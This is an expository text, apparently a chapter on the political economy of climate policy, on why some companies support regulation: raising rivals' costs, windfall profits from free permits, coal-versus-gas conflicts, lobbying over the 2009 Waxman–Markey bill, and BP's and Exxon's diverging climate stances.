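Finnegan and Meckling do not measure how easily companies can put their assets to other uses, but their findings on ownership are relevant. Ownership made little difference among fossil fuel companies and mattered mainly in other polluting industries, such as manufacturing. They suggest that fossil fuel managers see climate policy as a threat to their companies' existence whoever the shareholders are. If a company cannot profitably convert its assets, even patient shareholders have no later return from conversion to wait for. The same result could arise if fossil fuel companies favored Republicans for other reasons, such as access to public land for drilling.

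## When a regulated company gains from regulation

Some companies ask for rules that will raise their own costs, as the aluminum producer Alcoa did when it backed a national limit on carbon emissions in 2009. The value a company would lose under a rule helps explain why it would fight the rule, but not why it would ask for it. A company can still gain from a rule that raises its costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs much more. Companies can also gain as a group if a rule makes their product scarce, because customers then pay more for it.

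### When a rule costs rivals more

In 1914 Alcoa allegedly signed contracts with electric utilities that required them to withhold power from competing aluminum producers. Alcoa itself bought no electricity from these utilities. *Exclusion and Antitrust* treats the case as a classic example of what economists call raising rivals' costs.

Salop and Scheffman (1983) explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* why a company may do better by raising a competitor's costs than by starting a price war. A company that cuts its prices to drive out a competitor loses money at once and may not recover it later. If it raises the competitor's costs instead, the competitor cuts output, the price rises, and the company profits immediately, even if the competitor stays in business. A law can have the same effect. For example, a mandatory product standard may shut out rivals while costing the leading company almost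 nothing. The strategy is profitable if the price rises by more than the company's own average cost.

The political scientist Kennard (2020), in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, applied this idea to climate policy with a model of two companies that sell the same product. The price is *a* minus their combined output, so *a* is the price at which nobody would buy. Regulation adds *r/F* to the cost of each unit, where *r* is the strictness of the rule and *F* is the company's advantage in adjusting to it, such as newer machinery or a supply of clean power. Each company chooses the output that maximizes its own profit, given what the other produces. Company *i* then earns

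(*a* + *r*(1/*Fj* − 2/*Fi*))² / 9

where *j* is its rival. The table works this out for *a* = 10, *Fi* = 3 and *Fj* = 1.

| | No rule (*r* = 0) | Strict rule (*r* = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Added cost per unit, *i* and *j* | 0 and 0 | 1 and 3 |
| Price | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Output, *i* and *j* | 3.3 and 3.3 | 3.7 and 1.7 |
| Profit, *i* and *j* | 11.1 and 11.1 | 13.4 and 2.8 |

The price rises by 1.33, which is more than company *i*'s added cost of 1 but less than company *j*'s added cost of 3. In this model the price always rises by a third of the combined added costs, so company *i* gains only if its *F* is more than twice its rival's. With an *F* of 1.5, company *i*'s added cost would be two-thirds of its rival's, but its profit would still fall from 11.1 to 9.

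The two companies' joint profit falls from 22.2 to 16.2, because company *i* gains 2.3 and company *j* loses 8.3. Company *j* can therefore afford to spend more than three times as much lobbying against the rule as company *i* can spend lobbying for it. This makes a company with low adjustment costs unlikely to get a rule adopted by outspending its rival. Its support is more useful to a politician who already wants one.

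Governments often try to get a climate bill passed by helping the companies it would hurt most, but Kennard shows that this can backfire. If a subsidy raised company *j*'s *F* from 1 to 1.5, company *i* would no longer gain from the bill. Company *j* would still lose about half its profit, so the bill would lose company *i*'s support without winning over company *j*.

### Xcel, Alcoa and the 2009 climate bill

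Xcel Energy, the largest electricity provider in Colorado, opposed a 2004 ballot measure that required utilities to get part of their power from renewable sources. Voters approved it anyway. Xcel then discovered that the rule was a much heavier burden on its biggest competitors, which ran older and less efficient gas plants. These plants had usually undercut Xcel because their owners had already paid off the construction costs. Xcel gained market share, easily met its own obligations, and in 2007 joined a successful campaign for a stricter standard.

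Kennard tested whether companies behave this way more generally by studying support for the 2009 climate bill among companies listed on American stock markets. She counted a company as a supporter if it reported lobbying and also publicly backed the bill. Fewer than one in a hundred did both. She estimated rivals' costs using the share of each company's competitors in areas that had coal reserves or relied heavily on coal for electricity. When that share was one standard deviation above the average, a company was about 70% more likely to be a supporter, a rise from 0.8% to about 1.4%. Whether the company itself was in a coal area made little difference.

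The result fits the model, but supporters were rare. Missing data reduced the sample from 8,216 companies to 2,722 for one measure and 531 for the other. At the overall rate of support, the larger of these samples would contain about twenty supporters. Kennard got similar results after correcting for rare events and excluding outliers. She describes the findings as correlations. The location data are also imperfect, since a company's factories may be somewhere other than its recorded location.

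Share prices give some further support. In the ten days after the House of Representatives passed the bill, manufacturers' shares did worse on average than expected from the market's overall movement, but in many industries a minority of companies did better. Investors apparently expected those companies to gain from a law that would cost their industry money.

Alcoa promoted the 2009 climate bill even though energy accounts for about a fifth of the cost of making aluminum. By 2017, long-term contracts supplied hydroelectric power for nearly 70% of its smelting. Its American rival Noranda threatened to move to Mexico if the bill passed. Noranda's only smelter, in Missouri, bought its power from a utility that burned almost nothing but coal.

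This gap in costs looks like the one in the model, but the London Metal Exchange sets a world price for aluminum, and the United States imported about 60% of the primary aluminum it used. If the bill had forced Noranda to cut its output, the world price would hardly have moved, and Alcoa would have gained little to offset its own higher costs. The bill also contained special provisions for energy-intensive industries that faced foreign competition. Among companies in those industries, Kennard found little connection between rivals' costs and support for the bill. Alcoa may have cared more about these provisions than about Noranda's difficulties.

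Her model can include foreign competitors exempt from the rule. A company then gains if its *F* is more than *N*/(*M* − 1) times the harmonic mean of its domestic rivals' *F* values, where *N* is the number of companies in the market and *M* is the number subject to the rule. The harmonic mean is an average that gives extra weight to low values. With two companies, both regulated, the multiple is 2, as before. Adding one foreign competitor raises it to 3, which is just enough to eliminate company *i*'s gain in the example.

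With ten companies, all regulated, the multiple is only 10/9, so an advantage of a little over 11% would be enough. When there are many sellers, the price roughly follows the average company's costs, and a company whose costs are clearly below average gains. Cost differences may therefore have to be wider in a concentrated industry before a company supports a rule for this reason. In a less concentrated industry, more companies might gain, but each would have a smaller gain to spend on lobbying.

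### When a limit on output raises the price

Companies can gain from a limit on how much they can sell even if they all have the same costs. For example, five identical companies might have no production costs and sell in a market where the price is 12 minus total output. If each maximizes its own profit, each produces 2, so total output is 10, the price is 2, and the industry earns 20.

Now the government limits output to 5 and gives each company a free quota of 1. The price rises to 7 and the industry's profit to 35. The government enforces this environmental quota, whereas the companies would have trouble limiting output by agreement. If four of them produced only 1 each, the fifth could earn 16 by producing 4, but only 7 by producing 1. Such an agreement would also break antitrust law.

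Profit peaks at 36 when the limit is 6 and falls back to its unregulated level of 20 when the limit is 2. A limit of 1 lowers it to 11, and a ban eliminates it. The industry therefore gains from any cut in output smaller than 80% and loses from a larger one. A monopolist would gain nothing from a limit, because it would already be producing 6.

The free, tradable permits that American CFC producers and importers received under the Montreal Protocol worked much like this quota. Economists at the Federal Trade Commission warned in *Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (1988) that the permits could give these companies a windfall. EPA officials estimated the added profit at $7.2 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*. DuPont received 46% of the permits to sell CFCs in the United States, so its proportional share would have been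 about $3.3 billion.

The FTC economists wrote that the windfall could be smaller if costs per unit rose at lower volumes, if companies couldn't find another use for their factories, or if customers stopped buying when the price went up. They had no information on whether any of these conditions applied to CFCs. Demand fell faster than DuPont expected, but customers were preparing for a phase-out as well as reacting to the price.

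The prospect of profiting from scarcity does not explain DuPont's change of position very well. A company that wanted to earn as much as possible from its permits would have delayed the substitutes, because they reduce demand for CFCs and therefore the value of the permits. Both the EPA and the FTC economists worried about such delays. DuPont instead promised in March 1988 to stop making CFCs, which would eventually make its permits worthless.

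The idea of CFC permits also predated DuPont's support for controls. In *Allocating Chlorofluorocarbon Permits*, Palmer and Quinn (1981) studied rules that the EPA was then considering and compared selling permits with giving them away. The producers fought those rules. They may have feared that the government would sell the permits. An American quota also would not have bound their European rivals.

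### Why taxes and auctions remove the windfall

The windfall exists because companies receive valuable quotas for free. In the five-company example, free quotas raise the companies' total profit from 20 to 35. A tax of 6 per unit would also reduce output to 5 and raise the price to 7, but the companies would keep only 1 per unit, so their profit would fall to 5 and the government would collect 30. If the government auctioned the five permits instead, the price would still be 7, so competing bidders would pay nearly 7 for each permit and the companies would earn almost nothing.

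This gives companies a strong reason to care about the form of a rule as well as its strictness. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock tried to explain why governments so often limited quantities when most economists recommended taxes. According to Yohe's summary in *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, they argued that regulated companies prefer limits and have the means to press politicians for them. Keohane, Revesz and Stavins (1997), in *The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy*, observed that the few market-based environmental policies that existed at the time had nearly always given free permits to existing companies.

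Free permits also encourage companies to lobby for a larger share, which does nothing for the environment. In the example, each extra permit is worth 7, so a company could profitably spend up to 7 to win one from a rival. The FTC economists considered this spending a pure waste, because it only moves a right from one company to another. They preferred an auction to a fee, since the EPA could set the right fee only if it knew every producer's costs. They rejected the argument that producers needed the windfall to pay for research on substitutes, reasoning that a company could borrow the money if it expected the substitutes to be profitable.

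Congress chose a tax on CFCs, which raised $360 million in 1990 and more than $1 billion in 1994, according to the ILSR. To address foreign competition, the government refunded the tax on exported chemicals and charged importers for the CFCs that foreign manufacturers had used to make their goods. When it had no comparable American product as a reference, it charged a flat 5%.

A company can still gain from its rivals' higher costs when the regulation is a tax. In Kennard's example, the added costs of 1 and 3 could be tax payments on different amounts of pollution, and company *i* would still benefit. A company that is cleaner than its competitors may therefore support a tax that the industry as a whole opposes.

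### Substitutes for CFCs, and for oil

A complete ban makes quotas worthless, but it can still raise the profits of companies that sell a substitute. Suppose the government bans the five companies' product and customers accept a substitute that costs 3 per unit to make. If all five companies can make it, competition holds the price to 4.5 and their joint profit falls from 20 to about 11. If only two can make it, the price rises to 6 and each of the two earns 9, compared with 4 before the ban. The other three lose the profit of 4 that each had earned. To be one of the two producers, a company would be willing to invest up to 5 in research and new factories.

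In 1986 DuPont hoped to be like the two winners, selling expensive substitutes with few competitors. The large producers each planned to specialize in particular compounds, which would limit competition further. Maxwell and Briscoe identify small producers, especially in developing countries, as the main losers, and call the alliance between DuPont and environmentalists a coalition of "the green and the greedy". The rule created both kinds of gain by raising small producers' cost of staying in business and moving customers to a more expensive product.

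Oil companies could in principle profit from a mild limit too. OPEC governments have long restricted their output to support the price. In the five-company example, a cut of 5%, about the size of the Kyoto target, would raise the industry's profit from 20 to nearly 24 if the companies received their quotas for free. Yet many oil companies opposed the Kyoto Protocol.

One likely reason fossil fuel companies opposed climate policy is that they would not have held the quotas. The protocol limited emissions, not fuel production, and the gains from a quota go to whoever holds it. *Price Effects, Inefficient Environmental Policy, and Windfall Profits* examines how a limit on emissions can raise the price of what regulated companies sell and lower the price of the polluting inputs they buy. If the regulated companies are power companies, the polluting input is fuel, so they can profit from a limit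 that hurts their suppliers.

Oil companies also had reason to expect that later cuts would be much deeper than 5%. CFC producers likewise expected much deeper cuts to follow a freeze on their output, but DuPont had a lead in substitutes that it could sell afterwards. No oil company had a comparable lead in a product that would replace oil.

Oil companies' costs under a carbon tax also differ less than they may seem to, because most of the emissions come from burning the fuel, and those emissions are about the same whoever produced it. Suppose burning a barrel releases 90 units of carbon dioxide, while producing it releases 5 units at a clean company and 20 at a dirty one. A tax on all the emissions would cost the dirty company only 16% more per barrel (110 against 95). That is far below a ratio of two to one, though it could be enough for the clean company to gain in a market with many regulated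 sellers. If the tax covered only emissions from production, the ratio would be four to one, so a clean producer has more to gain from a narrow rule than from a broad one. Kennard points out that BP promoted the 2009 bill while ExxonMobil did not, but this contrast alone does not show that BP expected lower costs.

### Entry and uncertainty

Both models assume that no new companies enter the market. At a price of 7, with no production costs, newcomers would want to start selling, and the price would stay high only if something kept them out. Permits can keep them out, because a newcomer has to buy them from existing companies. The FTC economists worried that CFC producers would refuse to sell permits to potential competitors, and suggested that the EPA keep the power to reassign any permits that a producer hoarded.

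Ordinary pollution rules can also protect existing companies. Keohane and colleagues note that governments have typically set much stricter standards for new sources of pollution than for old ones. *How Large and Small Plants Fare Under Environmental Regulation* found that regulation reduced the number of plants and raised their average size in industries with major clean-up problems. This suggests that the costs hurt small plants more than large ones, but it does not show that the owners of large plants asked for the rules.

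Permits do not stop customers from switching to a different technology. The electronics manufacturers that gave up DuPont's cleaning solvent needed no permit to do so, and scarcity and high prices encouraged other CFC users to switch too.

The models also assume that companies know how a rule will affect them. If a limit of 5 might turn into a ban, the five companies without a substitute should support it only if they think it has more than a 57% chance of lasting. Otherwise, their expected profit would be less than the 20 they already earn. In Kennard's example, company *i* might not know whether its *F* is 3 or only 1, the same as its rival's. If its *F* were 1, its profit under the strict rule would be 5.4, so it should support the rule only if it is at least about 71% sure that its *F* is 3. A company that thought the two values equally likely would therefore oppose a rule that might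 help it. Such uncertainty could explain why Xcel campaigned for a stricter standard only after it had operated under the first one.

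## Where coal, oil, gas and electricity companies disagree

A carbon price makes every fossil fuel more expensive to use, but it affects coal much more than gas, so some power companies switch from coal to gas. Gas producers can therefore gain from a policy that hurts coal companies. Electricity companies can gain or lose, depending on what they burn and who pays when they close a plant.

### What a carbon price does to each fuel

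In 2019 American coal plants emitted 2,257 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour of electricity and gas plants emitted 976, according to official figures in Daily Energy Insider's *EIA report shows U.S. electric CO2 emissions decline*. The table applies a carbon price of $20 per metric ton to those rates. Its figures for running costs without the carbon price are assumptions.

| Per megawatt-hour | Coal plant | Gas plant |
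|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | 1.02 tons | 0.44 tons |
| Running cost without a carbon price | $25.0 | $32.0 |
| Added cost at $20 a ton | $20.5 | $8.9 |
| Running cost with the carbon price | $45.5 | $40.9 |

Grid operators generally run the cheapest plants first. In this example, they would run the coal plant first without a carbon price and the gas plant first if the carbon price were above about $12 a ton.

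Coal companies lose sales when coal plants stand idle. The political scientist Christian Downie reports that American power plants use almost 90% of the country's coal, so mines have few other customers.

Gas producers gain much of the business that coal loses. In 2023, U.S. coal-fired generation fell by 155 terawatt-hours, while gas-fired generation rose by 113 and solar by 21, according to the Energy Information Administration's *U.S. Energy-Related Carbon Dioxide Emissions*. There was no national carbon price that year, and coal plants closed because other sources were cheaper, but a carbon price would also shift generation away from coal. The gain for gas may not last, because at a carbon price of $20 a ton, a gas plant would still pay $8.90 more per megawatt-hour than a wind farm.

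Oil companies have less to lose in the short run. Burning a gallon of gasoline releases about 8.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so a carbon price of $20 a metric ton would add about 18 cents a gallon. Few drivers can quickly switch to another fuel, so refiners can pass on most of the cost. Oil companies lose more if the policy lasts long enough for drivers to replace their cars with electric ones.

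Electricity companies differ most among themselves. In a competitive wholesale market, every plant receives the price needed by the most expensive plant running. If that is a gas plant, a $20 carbon price raises the price of electricity by $8.90 per megawatt-hour. A nuclear plant's profit per megawatt-hour then rises by the same amount, the gas plant's stays the same, and a coal plant's falls by $11.60.

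The economist Kyle Meng (2014), in *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy*, sets out the general rule. When the price of an emission permit rises by a dollar, a company's profit changes by

extra revenue from higher product prices − extra cost of inputs + free permits received − emissions

with permits and emissions in tons. For the coal plant this comes to 0.44 − 0 + 0 − 1.02, a loss of 58 cents per megawatt-hour. Free permits for 57% of its emissions would cancel the loss.

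### Why utilities can afford to close plants

In much of the United States, a state commission sets the price of electricity. It lets the utility charge enough to cover fuel and other running costs, recover its investment in power plants, and earn a return on the unrecovered part of that investment. A utility can therefore usually pass the cost of carbon permits on to its customers.

Suppose a utility still has to recover $400 million of the cost of a coal plant. Its shareholders financed half of that amount and earn 10% a year on their half, or $20 million. If the utility closes the plant early, the utility commission may let it keep collecting the $400 million from customers, with a return. If it also builds a $1 billion replacement on the same terms, its shareholders earn another $50 million a year. The mining company that supplied the coal loses a customer, and nobody has to compensate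 it.

The commission can refuse to let the utility recover the $400 million, leaving shareholders with the loss. It may also reject the new plant because customers' bills would rise too much. The same rules can give a utility a reason to keep burning coal. If it spends $300 million on pollution controls for the old plant, its shareholders earn a further $15 million a year for as long as that money is outstanding. Companies that sell into competitive markets have no commission to guarantee that they recover their costs.

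Investor-owned utilities supply electricity to three-quarters of Americans and have influence in almost every state capitol. Joshua Basseches, who studies public policy at Tulane University, found that their reaction to carbon limits often depends on how each state organized its power system, sometimes decades earlier (Route Fifty, *Why some power companies support climate laws, but others don’t*, 2023).

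Meckling and Trachtman, in *The home state effect*, found that the strictness of a state's own climate policy and the position of its government also influenced whether utilities there supported the Clean Power Plan, the Obama administration's rule for limiting carbon emissions from existing power plants. A utility has a reason not to oppose its state government in Washington, because that government will later make decisions about its prices. Two utilities with similar plants in different states could therefore take opposite positions on a federal rule.

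### The US Climate Action Partnership

The US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP) tried to settle these differences before Congress wrote a bill. It brought together large companies and environmental groups, including the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had sued the EPA over CFCs. Alcoa and DuPont were founding members in 2007, and BP, ConocoPhillips, Shell, Caterpillar and Duke Energy also belonged.

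In January 2009 USCAP published a blueprint for a national cap-and-trade system. The House energy committee devoted its first hearing of the new Congress to the group's members, according to Power Magazine. Henry Waxman and Edward Markey said they had based their bill on the blueprint. The bill required the sectors it covered to cut emissions to 17% below 2005 levels by 2020 and 83% below by 2050.

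USCAP worked by consensus, so its proposals had to satisfy members with conflicting interests. For example, Inside Climate News' *Oil Giants BP, ConocoPhillips Drop Out of US Climate Action Partnership* (2010) reports that the group supported technology to capture carbon dioxide from coal plants, which suited its utilities but which several environmental groups opposed.

### Dividing the permits

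President Obama wanted the government to auction the permits, which would have cost companies tens of billions of dollars. The House decided to give most of them away in the early years, after what Electricity Forum's *Energy firms battle over climate bill* calls "fierce lobbying" by utilities. Over the life of the program, 60% of the permits would have been free.

Utilities also had to agree on how to share the emission permits. Suppose two utilities each sell half of the electricity, but one burns coal and emits all the carbon dioxide. If the government allots 100 permits by emissions, the coal burner gets them all. If it allots them by sales, each company gets 50. The Edison Electric Institute, whose members included both kinds of company, proposed a compromise that gave equal weight to emissions and sales. Here, the coal burner would get 75 permits and the other company 25. The House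 adopted this compromise for the companies that deliver electricity to customers. Those companies had to use the permits for their customers' benefit, but the permits still helped the companies by limiting the increase in bills.

The bill gave free permits to manufacturers whose industry was exposed to trade and spent more than 5% of the value of its output on energy. Meng estimated from share prices that the bill would leave companies just above the 5% line better off than those just below it, by about 6% of their market value.

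Oil refiners did much worse. The bill gave the electricity sector about 35% of the early permits and refiners about 2%, yet required refiners to cover the emissions of the cars and trucks that burned their fuel. The American Petroleum Institute (API) said this made refiners responsible for 44% of American greenhouse gas emissions, according to Climateer Invest (2010). The figure overstates the burden on refiners, who could have charged drivers more, but it shows why they objected to the division of the permits as well as the limit on emissions.

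Gas producers complained instead about the concessions to coal. BP America's spokesman said these would leave demand for gas flat or falling for 10 to 15 years, according to AFP's *Companies leave US climate coalition* (2010). ConocoPhillips' chief executive, Jim Mulva, testified at the January 2009 hearing as a member of USCAP, but a year later he objected that the bills penalized American refineries and "ignored the critical role that natural gas can play". After BP and ConocoPhillips left USCAP in February 2010, Shell was its only remaining oil company, alongside six utility groups, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP, ConocoPhillips drop out of Climate Action Program* (2010).

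Free permits for coal plants had helped win votes in the House, but they weakened the bill's main attraction for gas producers. As in Kennard's model, compensating the companies a rule hurts most can lose the support of those that expected to gain from it.

### Gas against coal

Gas producers had begun to lobby separately from the rest of the industry. They promoted gas as cleaner than coal, and two dozen members of Congress joined a new natural gas caucus. David Victor, an energy expert at the University of California, San Diego, thought the industry was dividing because companies increasingly expected a climate law to pass. Companies have little reason to fight over a bill's details if they expect to defeat it.

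Time magazine reported in 2012 that the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, had taken more than $25 million from the gas industry between 2007 and 2010 for its campaign to close coal plants. Most of it came from Aubrey McClendon, the chief executive of the gas producer Chesapeake Energy. The club stopped accepting the money in 2010, when its members were increasingly worried about gas drilling. Closing coal plants could increase demand for gas, so the donations fit the producers' commercial interest, but they did not commit the donors to limiting their own emissions.

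### Who lobbied for and against the bill

Companies spent over $700 million lobbying on the bill, about 14% of all lobbying spending in 2009 and 2010, according to Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy*. They lobbied on both sides. Kennard notes that the Louisiana utility Entergy called the proposed system "a major step forward" and lobbied for it.

Meng and Ashwin Rode's *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (2019) identified the expected winners and losers using a betting market that ran while Congress was considering the bill. A contract paid $1 if cap-and-trade became law, so a price of 50 cents implied a 50% chance of passage. If the price fell to 40 cents and a company's shares rose 1% more than usual market movements would predict, investors apparently thought the law would cost the company about 10% of its value.

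In the 2014 draft, Meng used this method to estimate that the bill would have cost companies listed on American stock markets $150 billion, or about 1% of their value. Few people traded in the betting market, so one large trader could have moved the price. Meng got similar results after leaving out the days when either of the two largest traders was active.

In Meng and Rode's 2019 study of lobbying on the Waxman–Markey climate bill, the companies expected to gain from the bill included General Electric and the utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and those expected to lose included Marathon Oil, Ford, Boeing and Walmart. Companies with more at stake spent more on lobbying. The expected winners outspent the expected losers, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, but Meng and Rode concluded that the losers' lobbying was more effective. They estimated that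 lobbying as a whole reduced the bill's chances of passing from 55% to 42%. Multiplying that 13-point drop by the $467 billion of climate damage the bill would have prevented gives a social cost of about $60 billion.

Meng and Rode used a model of lobbying to infer its effect from the relationship between companies' spending and what the companies stood to gain or lose. They did not observe lobbyists changing senators' votes. The 2014 draft had found no significant difference between winners and losers in the relationship between spending and stakes. The later finding of a difference matters because, if both sides had been equally effective, the winners' higher spending could have improved the bill's chances.

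*Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds* (Gabbatiss, 2019) reports three explanations from Meng and Rode for why companies that stood to lose from the bill may have lobbied more effectively: they may have organized better, known more about its consequences or lobbied on related issues. Meng and Rode said their data could not show which. The Senate's rules may also have helped these companies, because supporters needed 60 of 100 votes to end debate, so opponents could block the bill by persuading 41 senators.

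Kim, Urpelainen and Yang (2015), in *Electric utilities and American climate policy*, offer another possible explanation. They matched lobbying reports from 2009 and 2010 with the fuels that every American electric utility used. Utilities that used gas or renewable energy were much more likely than coal users to lobby individually, and they sought specific provisions that would benefit them. Coal users worked mainly through trade associations to stop the climate bill.

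This fits Olson's argument. Extra permits for one utility benefit that utility alone, while defeating the bill benefits every coal user.

Meng and Rode's estimate covers only listed companies, so it leaves out the associations that coal users relied on. Listed companies accounted for about 86% of spending on the bill, according to McMahon's *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion*. If the associations helped to defeat the bill, the estimate may overstate the effect of the lobbying done by the companies themselves that stood to lose from it. The error may be small, since trade associations and advocacy groups accounted for only 5% of spending, according to Meng's draft.

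### Defeat in the Senate

The House narrowly passed the bill on June 26, 2009. That November, Republican Senator Lindsey Graham joined the effort to write a Senate version, but the Democrats lost their 60th vote in January 2010, when Scott Brown won the late Edward Kennedy's seat. Graham withdrew in April. On July 22, the Senate gave up on cap-and-trade without voting on it.

Meng also mentions Obama's decision to put health care first and the rise of the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement. His study with Rode could not separate the effects of these events from lobbying's. Division among companies had helped get a bill written and passed by the House, but it was not enough to get the bill through the Senate, where supporters ended up only a few votes short.

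### When associations hide the disagreement

Suppose an association has two members that would each gain 5 from a law and one that would lose 30. The member facing the loss will spend more on the association's campaign and is more likely to leave if the association stays neutral. The other two may not think their gain is worth fighting for. The association will probably oppose the law, even though most of its members would gain from it.

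Something similar happened in the American Coalition for Clean Coal Electricity (ACCCE), a lobby group for companies that mine, transport and burn coal. Duke Energy belonged to both ACCCE and USCAP. It left ACCCE during the 2009 debate, saying the group was "constrained by influential member companies", according to Climate Investigations Center's *Coal's Lonely Lobbyists*. API likewise campaigned against the House bill while three of its members, BP, ConocoPhillips and Shell, belonged to USCAP.

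A company that disagrees with its trade association's campaign can still help fund it without the public knowing how much it paid. Scientific American notes that associations must report what they spend on lobbying but not what each member contributed.

Associations are more likely to adopt the position of their most opposed members when a rule only imposes costs, because the members have nothing to trade. The Edison Electric Institute avoided this problem in 2009 because it had free permits to divide, which could compensate coal-burning members without eliminating the other members' gains.

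Power companies gave the coal industry less support as they burned less coal. Coal's share of American electricity fell from 50% in 2005 to 23% in 2019. Legal Planet's *The Downward Spiral of the Coal Industry* (2016) describes a coal lawyer complaining that the Utility Air Regulatory Group, which fought air pollution rules for power companies, had become an unreliable ally because many of its members no longer cared much about coal. The American Coalition for Clean Coal Electricity's revenue fell from $53.7 million in 2009 to $19.5 million in 2014, and its spending on lobbying and politics fell from $8.5 million to $1.9 million. The utilities Ameren and DTE Energy later left the coalition too.

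But many utilities still opposed limits on carbon after the coal lobby weakened. For *Fighting for king coal's crown*, Downie interviewed energy executives about the 2009 bill and the Clean Power Plan, and concluded that supporters of climate regulation could exploit divisions within the coal and utility industries. Later evidence suggests that this is difficult. InfluenceMap's *Utilities Lobbying to Slow Energy Transition in United States* (2022) found that four of the 25 largest investor-owned utilities broadly supported strong climate policy, ten had mixed positions and eleven obstructed it. The next year, as the EPA prepared new limits for power plants, InfluenceMap's *Utility Engagement on U.S. Power Plant Rules* found that nearly the same utilities that had fought the Clean Power Plan were preparing to oppose the new limits.

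The utility industry lobbied for President Biden's climate law, which offered billions of dollars in subsidies, according to The Daily Climate. A regulated utility can support subsidies for new plants and still oppose a deadline for closing old ones.

### Rising demand for electricity

American electricity demand barely grew for about fifteen years after the mid-2000s, so gas companies could sell more to power plants mainly by replacing coal. New data centers and factories have since increased demand. If gas supplies 40 of 100 units of electricity and total demand stays flat, gas can reach 50 only if other sources lose 10. If demand rises to 110, gas can gain the same 10 units while coal keeps all its sales. Growth therefore gives gas producers less reason to press for coal plants to close.

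Closing a coal plant is harder for a utility when demand is growing, because the utility has to replace the plant and build for new customers at the same time. In July 2025 Georgia's regulators allowed Georgia Power, a subsidiary of Southern Company, to run some coal units longer than planned, largely to supply data centers. The EPA has since repealed its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the basis for its carbon rules, so utilities also have less reason to prepare for federal limits.

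Recent spending figures do not suggest that companies have moved towards supporting climate policy. In the May 2026 version of their study, Leippold and colleagues estimate that listed American companies spent an average of $267,000 a year lobbying against climate policy and $195,000 lobbying for it. In 2009, companies expected to gain from climate policy spent more on lobbying than those expected to lose. These figures do not establish that the balance changed, because the newer study identifies the sides by political donations and averages over many years, while the 2009 comparison identifies them by share prices.

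Some coal plants have stayed open even though their owners wanted to close them. In May 2025 the US Department of Energy ordered the Michigan utility Consumers Energy to keep its J.H. Campbell coal plant running, eight days before it was due to close. The department said the region might otherwise run short of power, and renewed the order in August and November. Federal regulators let Consumers Energy recover the cost from customers across much of the Midwest, so its shareholders had little reason to fight the order. The company complied, but Michigan's attorney general challenged the order in court.

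## Why European and American oil companies took different positions

Electricity companies disagreed about carbon limits partly because some burned coal and others did not. The largest oil companies were more alike, since BP, Shell and Exxon all earned most of their money by producing oil and gas and competed in many of the same countries. Yet in 1997 the heads of BP and Exxon gave speeches with nearly opposite messages about climate change, and for about two decades afterwards European oil companies were generally more willing to accept limits on emissions.

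### Two speeches in 1997

In a speech at Stanford University on May 19, 1997, BP's chief executive, John Browne, said leading scientists had reached an "effective consensus" that people were influencing the climate (Browne, 1997, *Climate Change Speech*). He promised that BP would control its own emissions, pay for more research, support projects such as forest conservation, invest in solar power and take part in the policy debate.

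Browne rejected drastic limits on fossil fuels and said new energy sources would supplement oil and gas. He expected world oil demand to grow from 73 million barrels a day to more than 85 million within ten years, which he thought would be very profitable for efficient companies.

In a speech in Beijing on October 13, 1997, Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, called climate models "notoriously inaccurate" and claimed that the Earth was cooler than it had been twenty years earlier (Raymond, 1997, *Energy*). He relied on satellite readings of the atmosphere, but thermometers at the surface showed warming over the same period.

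Raymond and Browne both pointed out that people cause only a small share of the carbon dioxide entering the atmosphere, which Raymond put at 4%. He thought it defied common sense to expect cutting such a "tiny sliver" to affect the climate. Browne compared human emissions to a small weight on a precisely balanced scale, which is closer to how the climate works. Suppose nature releases 96 units a year and absorbs 98, and people add 4. The amount in the atmosphere then grows by 2 units a year, even though the natural flows are much larger than the human one.

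Browne and Raymond also agreed that the science was uncertain, but they disagreed about how much harm waiting would do. Raymond said temperatures in the middle of the twenty-first century would hardly depend on whether governments acted immediately or in twenty years. If he was right, governments would lose little by waiting for better evidence. But carbon dioxide accumulates, and a power station built during those twenty years might run for another forty, so the delay would affect temperatures much more after mid-century.

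Shell changed its position at about the same time as BP. In October 1997, months before it left the Global Climate Coalition, it set up a renewable energy business and promised it more than $500 million over five years. *Winds of change* (2001) describes oil and car companies as increasingly moving towards support for the Kyoto Protocol, a description that fits the European companies better than the American ones.

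### Similar assets

Differences in assets do not seem to explain why BP and Exxon took different positions, since there is little sign that BP had less to lose from climate policy. Browne said BP's oil operations and chemical plants released about 9 million tonnes of carbon a year, or about 95 million including customers' use of its products. About nine-tenths of the emissions therefore came from customers, as they do for any large oil producer, so a broad carbon tax would have affected BP and Exxon in much the same way.

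Gas producers can gain from a carbon price, so Exxon's fuel mix should have made it more favorable to one than BP was. Gas made up a larger share of Exxon's output than of BP's in 1997, because BP did not buy the gas-rich American company Amoco until the following year.

The European and American companies were still similar in later years. *The clean energy claims of BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil and Shell* (Li, Trencher and Asuka, 2022) covers these companies from 2009 to 2020. Oil and gas production generally brought in 70% to 85% of earnings at ExxonMobil and Shell, and up to 90% at Chevron. BP's share fell to about 60%, but only late in the period. None of the four steadily reduced its oil reserves.

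Refining assets may explain some of the smaller differences between companies. *Transition, hedge, or resist?* (Green, Hadden and colleagues, 2022) found that, among large listed oil companies from 2004 to 2019, those making more progress on cutting carbon tended to have smaller refining businesses. Refineries use a lot of energy and are expensive to convert. But Shell was a large refiner, so refining does not explain why it sided with BP.

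### Politics at home

Skjærseth and Skodvin (2001) concluded in *Climate Change and the Oil Industry* that the conditions for changing an oil company's climate strategy probably lay in its political surroundings rather than in the company itself. They later developed the argument in a book of the same title on ExxonMobil, Shell and Statoil, the Norwegian state-controlled company now called Equinor.

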